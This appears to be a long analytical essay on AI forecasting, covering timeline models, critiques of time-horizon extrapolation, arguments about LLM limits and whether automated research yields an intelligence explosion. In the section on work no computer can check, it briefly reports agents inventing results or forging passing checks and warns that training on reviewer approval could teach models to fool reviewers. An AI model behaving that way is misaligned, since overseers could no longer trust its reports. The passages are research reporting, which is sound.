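| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
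| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7x | February 2027 |

Where a row has two dates, they reflect different assumptions. The date for research taste is July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The extrapolations in the first four rows leave out any further speedup as AI automates more research, so they are cautious in that respect. But the mid-2028 date relies on staff reports of their own speed, which the authors concede may be too high.

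The last row comes from running the August model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2x in May makes the dates later, because in runs chosen only to match November, AI's contribution tends to grow faster than a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x over those six months.

February 2027 is the earliest date in the table and probably the least reliable, because it comes from rare runs of a model that had just been badly surprised. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in the model, which gave the November result a 4% chance, and thought the result would have had a 40% chance if the model was wrong. Confidence in the model should then fall to

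(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.40) ≈ 47%

The simpler methods avoid this problem, but most of them use METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in those would affect several dates at once. Mowshowitz adds that on an exponential trend, small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when things happen.

Based on these results, the forecasters predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

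They are less sure why the August model was wrong. They tried different parameters and changes to the model itself but reached no strong conclusion, and they called the analysis "highly preliminary". The first possible explanation they list concerns coding by systems close to the automated-coder level.

In the typical run that matches 1.7x, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That looks too high given METR's November tests, in which METR staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. However, in August Halstead had reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. AI's taste may therefore be good enough to speed up work with a clear measure of success but still poor elsewhere.

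An earlier correction may also have gone too far. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding about five years later than a comparable version of the model published with *AI 2027*. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate all coding. In the old model, doubling research output always doubled the pace of progress, even though improvements get harder to find. It also had a bug. It was right to fix both problems, but the changes moved the model further from what METR later found at Anthropic.

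### The shape of the curve

The most detailed criticism of these methods came in 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as "titotal" and who went through the code behind *AI 2027*. Part of that forecast assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, even infinitely many doublings take only

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

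The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value, even a nanosecond. The table starts from 15 minutes, as *AI 2027* does, and leaves out any speedup from AI doing research.

| Time horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 42 months | 28 months |
| Ten years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
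| A trillion years of work | 238 months | 45 months |

If every doubling of the time horizon takes the same time, setting the milestone at ten years instead of one month delays the predicted date by 31 months. If each doubling is faster than the last, the delay is only nine months. The date therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, and less on the choice of milestone than it should. The data did not determine which curve was right. METR's graph then had 11 points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them almost equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in that year.

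*AI 2027* gave a theoretical reason for expecting each doubling of AI's time horizon to take less time than the last. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has, in a natural sense, an infinite time horizon, so a trend that leads to such an AI must eventually shoot upwards. *AI 2027* acknowledged that METR scores success rates, which could keep falling as tasks get longer even for a superhuman AI, so the measured horizon might never become infinite. Titotal didn't think it reasonable to expect infinite horizons at all, since an AI that could do tasks taking a person a thousand years would already be extremely powerful. Even if *AI 2027*'s argument is right, it gives no reason to expect the upturn before 2030 rather than much later.

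Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted that titotal had found several mistakes and paid a $500 reward. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and challenged others to produce a better forecast. The challenge is fair, because titotal deliberately offered no alternative, and uncertainty about the shape of a curve is no reason to assume a long wait. But the criticism is still a strong argument against treating the dates as very precise.

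The newer model treats the shape of the curve as uncertain, but its forecasts still depend heavily on that shape. Kwa found that varying the parameter controlling whether doublings get faster could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's version gave 2029, or 2034 if the doubling time stayed constant. With a constant doubling time of about four months, the pace of recent years, it gave 2030. The choice of curve matters less when time horizons are already doubling quickly, because there are fewer years left for the curves to diverge.

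Kwa's alternative model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that people remain responsible for whatever AI can't do, so the speedup from automating a share *f* of research is

speedup = 1 / (1 − *f*)

Kwa estimated that AI had automated 25–50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, which gives a speedup of 1.33x to 2x. Automating 99% would give a speedup of 100x. He chose to assume that AI never automates everything, and his median date for reaching 99% was 2032. He spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. But he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

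Moderates could cite Kwa's date, which is about five years later than most of those in the November table. But he published it in February, so he could not take METR's report on Anthropic into account. Sceptics have to argue that the trends will not continue.

These trends could break if growth in computing power slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) sets out a theory in which time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of computation for research and training. If growth in computation halved, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months. A forecaster who simply extends METR's line is therefore assuming that companies will keep adding chips at the recent rate. The AI Futures Model allows for slower growth in chips and staff, but this requires forecasting that growth too.

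### Milestones set by judgment

Choosing the level that counts as the milestone is just as subjective. Kwa, commenting on the December 2025 model, called a time horizon of either three years or 125 years "complete overkill" for the point where coding stops being the bottleneck. Halstead defended 125 years as possibly reasonable, while Kokotajlo agreed with Kwa that it was far too long. The switch to uplift is the best reply to this criticism, because a large disagreement about the required uplift moves the date by only a few months.

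Uplift doesn't help forecast the next milestone, top-expert-dominating AI. That forecast requires converting skill at AI research into skill at law, medicine and everything else, and the forecasters describe their method for doing so as very rough. Tadepalli doubts this step, and METR's report on Anthropic contains no evidence about it. The 35–65% forecast therefore has weaker support than the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

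### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The authors set their dates by assuming that companies will go as fast as is technically feasible. They think this is more informative than guessing how governments and companies might slow progress. It therefore matters how easily a slowdown could change the dates.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, though he thinks the true effect is slightly longer. The effect is small because Anthropic can keep improving its algorithms during the pause and use the improvements when the training run starts.

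A wait between finishing a model and using it for research has more effect. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days. If companies applied the 14-day rule throughout the transition to superintelligence, Lifland expects the superhuman AI researcher to arrive about two weeks later and top-expert-dominating AI about four weeks later. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, he estimates delays of about two months for the first and 3.5 to 5 months for the second, with high uncertainty.

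*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate how much a waiting period for each new AI model would delay superintelligence. The estimated delay is 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to every new model, but even the 60-day rule adds only about four months because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

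Amodei argued earlier that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. Their figures come from a model whose August version underestimated how much AI was speeding up research. If the current version still underestimates this, keeping the newest models out of research would cause a longer delay than they calculated.

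## Arguments about the limits of large language models

Forecasts that extend a trend will be wrong if something stops it. Sceptics have proposed several possible obstacles, some related to how LLMs work and others to the chips and money they require. The claim that LLMs cannot handle unfamiliar problems became harder to defend in 2026, when the best models scored almost perfectly on puzzles designed to expose that weakness. The claim that they only recombine what they have seen also became harder to defend that year, after AI solved dozens of famous open problems in mathematics. Sceptics' arguments about LLMs' ability to learn on the job, and to do work that no computer can check, have held up better.

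### Errors that compound

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. Yann LeCun has long used this reasoning against LLMs, which write an answer one fragment at a time, basing each on what they have already written. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he called such models "doomed" in September 2025 and said that nobody could make them factual or controllable.

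Let *p* be the chance of getting one step right. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*. The agent has an even chance of finishing a task of length

*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

| Reliability per step | Completes 20 steps | Completes 100 steps | Length with an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | About 14 steps |
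| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent finish tasks ten times as long. Time horizons could therefore keep doubling even as gains in accuracy shrink.

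The algebra is right, but the argument also assumes that mistakes are independent and can't be undone (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). In practice agents undo mistakes, and how often depends on the work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people look for the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs. Software agents still solved the task 72% of the time after going wrong, because a failing test or an error message usually exposed the problem. Agents doing general computer tasks in a terminal recovered only 19% of the time. They usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to confirm a fix.

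Those rates make a large difference over a whole task. The software agents went wrong after 3.0% of correct steps, and their runs averaged 28 steps. If they never recovered from a mistake, they would finish about 0.97²⁸, or 43%, of their tasks. If they recovered in 72% of the runs that went wrong, they would finish 84%. For the computer tasks, with an error rate of 5.3% and 33 steps, the same calculation gives 17% without recovery and only 32% with it.

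Mistakes also come in clusters, which the simple formula leaves out. After a wrong step, the software agents got the next one wrong 40.4% of the time. Sinha and colleagues found one possible cause in a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked for a running total as more words came in. Models that answered without reasoning made more mistakes when the researchers planted wrong answers earlier in the conversation, as if they were imitating their own errors. Reasoning models did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

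In real work, a wrong step can also leave behind a broken file that causes trouble later. Some tasks are harder than others, so their runs contain more mistakes throughout. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that this may explain part of the clustering of mistakes. It also concludes that an agent's chance of completing a long run depends mainly on how fast it detects and repairs its mistakes.

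So compounding error doesn't set a fixed limit on what LLMs can do, but it remains a serious problem wherever feedback is poor. When nothing was visibly broken, the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied caught their own first mistake only about one time in seven. In 84% of failed software and computer runs, the last step looked correct. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that runs typically either go fine or fail badly, for reasons researchers can't yet predict. A manager would find that harder to handle than consistently mediocre work.

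### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel blames the modest productivity of current models on their inability to learn on the job. A new employee may be of little use in the first week but indispensable after a year of learning from the work. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed after release, so all it retains from a year of work at a company is what is in the notes and documents it can read.

Models do learn within a single conversation, because everything they have read so far affects what they write next. But when a conversation gets too long, the software has to compress it into a summary, which requires guessing what will matter later. *The Horizon Gap* gives the example of an agent that receives a safety rule at the start of a long job and doesn't need it for hours. If the summary keeps only what seems useful for the task, it may omit the rule, and the agent may then break it when it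 finally applies. Much of what an experienced employee knows, such as which client dislikes phone calls, is also easy to leave out.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from simple, unfamiliar video games whose rules the model had to work out by playing. The model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software preserved its full reasoning between moves and compressed it only in longer games. This suggests that part of the weakness lies in the software around the model, which developers can improve without a scientific breakthrough.

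With its reasoning preserved, Astra also learned from fewer moves than people did, using fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. But the human testers got through about nine games in a 90-minute session, and learning a game in ten minutes is very different from learning a job over six months. And practice did not help the models that Epoch AI tested on the board game Earthborne Rangers.

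Developers could also get round the problem by regularly retraining a model on records of its work. Every copy would then have what the model learned, whereas each human employee has to learn it separately. But clients would have to share private records, and developers would need some way to tell which past work was good. Further training on one kind of work can also damage a model's other skills.

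This argument explains better than any other why a system that solves famous open problems can still produce work that Epoch AI's staff would reject. It is a much weaker reason to expect a long delay, because nobody has shown that LLMs can't learn this way, and Patel thinks automated researchers may find out how to make them do so.

### Unfamiliar problems and models of the world

LeCun's deeper objection is that predicting text doesn't give a system a model of how the world works. In a discussion published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he says that a system with such a model could predict the effects of its actions and so work backwards from a goal, for instance to find changes that would give a chemical compound a desired property. JEPA, his proposed alternative to LLMs, learns to predict an abstract summary of what happens next, such as in a video, and ignores unpredictable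 details. Gary Marcus makes the related complaint that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training data and break down on others.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, turned this complaint into a series of tests. In ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no outside knowledge. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public.

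In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), Chollet said that LLMs' scores on ARC-AGI-1 had taken four years to rise from 0% to 5%. Then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, and Chollet called it a surprising and important jump. But in spring 2025 the best models scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a result that sceptics often cited.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with the games that Astra played. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan a way to win (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 of the two models' games and named one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", a failure close to what LeCun would have predicted.

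That weakness did not last. By 24 July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% and beaten five public games that no model had beaten before, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports. GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September. These are recent scores from ARC Prize's leaderboard:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
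| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October 2026 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

The last two rows show that a model can solve most of the grid puzzles and still do very badly at the games. Exploring an unfamiliar setting therefore seems to be a separate ability, which the leading models acquired within a few months.

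Astra's notes also show that it tracked objects and their rules in a compact shorthand it invented for each game. When ARC Prize let it run code in one maze game, it wrote a program to find its way, added rules for combat, then added the movements of patrolling guards. It also compared its predictions with what happened. This seems to be a model of the world, at least of a small world.

Sceptics have two good replies. The first is that companies may have trained their models on many similar games. The models could not have memorised the test games, which were private, but training on similar ones might produce a jump from under 1% to nearly 100% in a few months. The second is that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. ARC Prize itself says this, and says that a perfect score is not proof of AGI.

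Robots may be a better test of LeCun's view. Hans Moravec, a computer scientist, observed in 1988 that it was easier to make computers match experts at draughts than match a one-year-old at perception and movement. His explanation, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, was that evolution had far longer to refine movement than abstract reasoning. Loading a dishwasher may therefore be harder than it looks, and an AI's success at reasoning is weak evidence of how close robots are to doing such tasks. This matters a lot for definitions of AGI that include physical work, but hardly at all for those that cover only remote jobs.

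### Mathematics and the charge of recombination

Another common objection is that LLMs only recombine what they have seen. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this because training data can't contain an answer that nobody has found. At the start of 2026, AI had solved few open problems that mathematicians cared much about. In June, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level questions, according to Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026). In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still described answers to problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician, as AI's greatest successes in mathematics.

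That month OpenAI also published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, each for less than $2,000 of computation. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which is a normal rate for research mathematics. For 42% of the problems, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

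A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis concerns a function whose zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis says that they all sit on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edges. In October, OpenAI's model ruled them out in a quarter of the strip. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the announcement as four pages on Alpöge's website, accompanied by 17 million lines of Lean.

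The wave of solutions took only a few months. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) sees no precedent for it in the history of science. djbinder includes solutions by people who relied heavily on AI.

Computers' skill at finding counterexamples does not explain most of OpenAI's 372 results, because most were general proofs, which no search through examples can supply. Only 78 of the results, or 21%, were counterexamples. A machine can look for these by searching through many numbers for one that breaks a claim about all numbers.

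Some of the proofs do recombine known ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric shape with an object from a distant branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports finding it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". The October paper on the Riemann hypothesis presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also proves a new result to do so.

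These results refute the claim that LLMs can only reproduce close variants of solutions they have seen. Most human mathematics combines existing ideas, so even if LLMs work this way too, that is no reason to think they can't make discoveries.

The results don't show whether AI can do the other parts of a mathematician's work. People chose almost all the famous problems and stated them precisely. Another part of the work is inventing concepts that make a whole field clearer, which no computer can score. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he thinks people could do all sorts of new things with the ideas once they understood them. OpenAI published its prompts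 for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received on the rest.

### Work that no computer can check

OpenAI's model also failed at about nine in ten of the problems it tried. This hardly matters in mathematics. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computation for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost the same, OpenAI paid at most about $11,000 per success. A computer can also identify a correct Lean proof, so nobody has to read the failures.

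Suppose an office used an AI with the same success rate and had a reviewer who approved 90% of the good work and 10% of the bad. Of every 1,000 attempts, 93 would be good and 907 bad. The reviewer would approve about 84 of the good ones and 91 of the bad ones, so more than half of the approved work would be wrong.

The same problem affects training. If reinforcement learning used these approvals as its reward, most of the reward would go to bad work, and the model might get better at fooling the reviewer. Exact checkers avoid this in maths and code, so sceptics doubt that success there will carry over to work that depends on judgment. They can point to the disappointment of late 2025 and to METR's November tests of judgment.

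Rahman and colleagues found that some agents invented results or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended, science-style tasks where no automatic test would have exposed the fabrication. Frontier models were also poor reviewers. The best of six found the exact first mistake in fewer than a third of the long software and computer runs.

But reviewing is a skill that models can learn. The same researchers trained Scout, a very small model, on runs in which people had marked the mistakes, then used it to choose the best of several attempts by an agent. Success on a test of computer tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Some of the skill carried over to scientific data analysis, which was absent from Scout's training, where success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. Those scientific questions also had right answers, so the result doesn't show whether a model could learn to judge which experiments are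 worth running.

The recent jump in scores on the Remote Labor Index gives optimists stronger evidence, because many of its projects are designs and videos that only a person can grade. Abilities that models gained from automatically checked tasks may have carried over to this work, or companies may have trained their models on more human judgments of it. The lack of an automatic check has slowed progress but not stopped it. Models should still improve later at work with slow and disputed results, such as setting a company's strategy, than at work that a client can judge in an hour.

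### Chips, power, data and money

Even if LLMs have no built-in limit, their developers might run out of the resources to improve them. Epoch AI studied four possible limits on the size of training runs: electricity, chip production, data and the time signals take to travel between chips. It estimated that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this is about as big a leap as that from GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4.

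The estimate describes what is physically feasible and assumes that someone will pay for it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that a $1 trillion computing cluster would be close to the limit of what the American economy could sustain. Growing 10,000-fold between 2023 and 2030 means growing about 3.7-fold a year. Suppose that spending then levels off, and that better chips provide 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year. The growth rate falls to

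ln(1.4) / ln(3.7) ≈ 0.26

or about a quarter of what it was. If time horizons grow in proportion to computation, as one theory of the trend holds, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 14 months. Progress would still be quick by the standards of most technologies, but many forecasts would move back by years.

Data could become scarce sooner for some kinds of work than for others. Developers may run out of human-written text and have to generate more of their training data. In mathematics and programming, a model can produce endless new exercises and a computer can check the answers. Law and management have no such supply of checkable exercises, so a shortage of data would probably widen the gap between how well models do checkable work and how well they do other work.

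Money could be the first limit to take effect. The largest technology companies still plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres and their chips, and they need AI to earn a return on it. Shares tied to AI fell sharply in autumn 2026 as investors worried about financing and profits. Lower share prices make it harder for smaller developers and data-centre builders to raise money, and a long slump could bring the levelling-off forward by several years.

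The falls are poor evidence that the technology has stalled, since they came in the same weeks as METR's report on Anthropic and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They also have little bearing on forecasts for 2027, because companies have already built or ordered most of the chips they will use by then. A spending slump would matter much more for a moderate forecast of AGI in the mid-2030s, after several more years of growth that investors have not yet paid for.

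## Whether automated AI research would lead to superintelligence

Forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 usually combine two claims: that AI will soon do AI research without people, and that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good treated the second as a consequence of the first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes his argument that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

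Good's conclusion is less certain than he thought. Improvements get harder to find, so each might take more work than the last one saved. An AI could also become very good at AI research but stay mediocre at medicine or law. Automation would very likely speed up progress, but nobody yet has good enough data to say whether progress would keep accelerating on its own.

### Davidson's loop

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, describes the process as a loop that runs on a fixed supply of chips:

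more capable models → more research labour → more total research effort → more capable models

Labour here means the thinking and programming that people and AI do, adjusted for quality. Total effort also includes the computation for experiments. An intelligence explosion can happen only if the feedback loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

METR's November report on Anthropic led Davidson to think the link from models to labour is much stronger than he had believed. Anthropic's models had gained about two years' worth of progress on the capability index, and he would have expected that to add far less labour than the report implies. He changed his view of the link from labour to total effort only slightly, because a shortage of computation for experiments could still slow things down later. He changed his view of the link from effort to better models a bit, since METR thinks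 causes other than AI helped in late 2025.

The speedup can be evidence for an intelligence explosion even if AI didn't cause it. If progress became easier for some other reason, then research effort produces more improvement than anyone thought, which also makes an explosion more likely. This argument fails if the speedup came from a surge in hiring or in computation for experiments, and Tadepalli suspects the latter. Davidson thinks it "could still go either way" and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

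### How strong the loop has to be

Researchers summarise the strength of the loop with a number called *r*, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so labour grows in step with efficiency. Suppose also that researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's work. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers supply it. It therefore takes

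2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long. At *r* = 1.2 this is 0.89, so progress accelerates, and at *r* = 0.8 it is 1.19, so progress slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling takes | Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 14 months | About 6 years |
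| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1 month | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4 days | 10 months |

If *r* is just above 1, the acceleration is fairly gentle at first. The sudden explosion that many people imagine requires an *r* nearer 2, or a much faster start.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collects the published estimates and adds his own. The others come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, from Davidson with two different co-authors, and from a group led by Ege Erdil, a moderate.

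| Estimate | Based on | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the falling cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
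| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Efficiency gains compared with growth in research inputs | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. Tadepalli's figure shows why the ranges are hard to narrow. He estimates that efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year and research staff about 1.24 times, and dividing the first by the second gives an *r* of 1.07. But the four sources he combines for efficiency differ by a factor of 13, and using each one alone would give values of *r* from 0.1 to 1.4.

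All of these values also describe research by people. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of work on self-improving AI, points out that gains over a few generations of models don't imply lasting acceleration, partly because checking each new generation may take more resources.

Tadepalli also objects to relying on *r* alone because it treats many weak researchers as equal to one good one. On that assumption, enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore tracks both how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI has mastered and what share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only the first improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only the second improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks.

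He ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. In 49% of runs, AI took over new tasks and became more efficient fast enough for an explosion. In another 37%, it took over new tasks fast enough but its efficiency grew too slowly. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model ignores the computation needed to run experiments, which makes an explosion look easier. It also leaves out the possibility of an explosion driven by AI with better research taste than any human, which makes an explosion look harder.

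Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much extra research each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes possible. They take *r* to be about 1 and estimate that the index rises 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows 2.7-fold. The loop then sustains itself if

1 × (extra research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

or if each point adds at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching between them would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a 4x uplift after a rise of 16 points, which is only about 9% a point even if they didn't exaggerate. In September the group concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but seemed to be getting stronger.

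METR's report doesn't clearly change that result. If AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers 10x, as Cotra estimates, and the whole speedup came in a year when the company's index rose about 29 points, the gain is still only 8% per point. But the threshold is as uncertain as *r*. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. That estimate would raise *r* to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough.

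Automation would still matter if *r* were below 1. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson enters his quick best guesses for a world without an explosion, where the supply of chips grows at a steady rate, and finds that software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all AI progress, the overall pace slightly more than doubles. METR thinks Anthropic has already reached about that pace while people still do part of the research, so his guesses may be too low.

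### Experiments that labour cannot replace

If computation for experiments is essential, a million AI researchers will eventually sit idle waiting for chips. But if labour can substitute for computation, they can think harder about which experiments to run, or run small ones and extrapolate from the results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether labour can substitute for computation in AI research by studying how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries in that period, and how far a company shifts towards the cheaper input shows how easily one can replace the other. Economists call this measure the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, labour can make up for scarce computation, while below 1 the scarcer input limits progress.

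Their two models gave opposite answers. In the first, they counted raw computation and found an elasticity of 2.58, which leaves room for an explosion. In the second, they counted how many experiments near the size of the best current models a company could afford, and these become more expensive as models grow. That elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

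They had only 27 data points, each covering one company in one year, and no direct data on how much computation went to research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computation for experiments in 2024. Using the wrong proportion would do no harm if the true one stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the second result could be badly wrong.

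Newer evidence comes from Anthropic. Davidson first wrote that it ruled out strong versions of the bottleneck view. Six days later, he wrote only that it "counts against the most extreme" version, in which extra labour barely helps. He finds it more plausible that computation will eventually limit progress to several times today's pace. METR's report can't show whether such a limit exists, because Anthropic has only reached about twice its old pace.

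Even a mild dependence on experiments makes an explosion harder. Whitfill and Wu show that if labour and computation each have a fixed weight in research, an explosion requires *r* multiplied by the weight on labour to be greater than 1. *r* must therefore be above 2 with Cotra's equal weights, or above about 1.8 with Ryan Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour. Only one central estimate in the table exceeds the lower threshold, and only slightly.

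### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, as an example. In a training run of about 10^15 calculations, the transformer matched the performance of the previous leading design with a sixth of the computation. At 10^17, it needed a twenty-eighth.

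Much of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from using the same few ideas at larger scale. The study that Forethought draws on estimates that algorithms for pre-training became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 calculations, the gain would have been only 155 times, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

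An explosion on a fixed supply of chips would not have that help. If a fixed supply also roughly halves *r*, even Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to about 0.95. This is a serious problem for anyone who assumes past progress would continue if computing power stopped growing.

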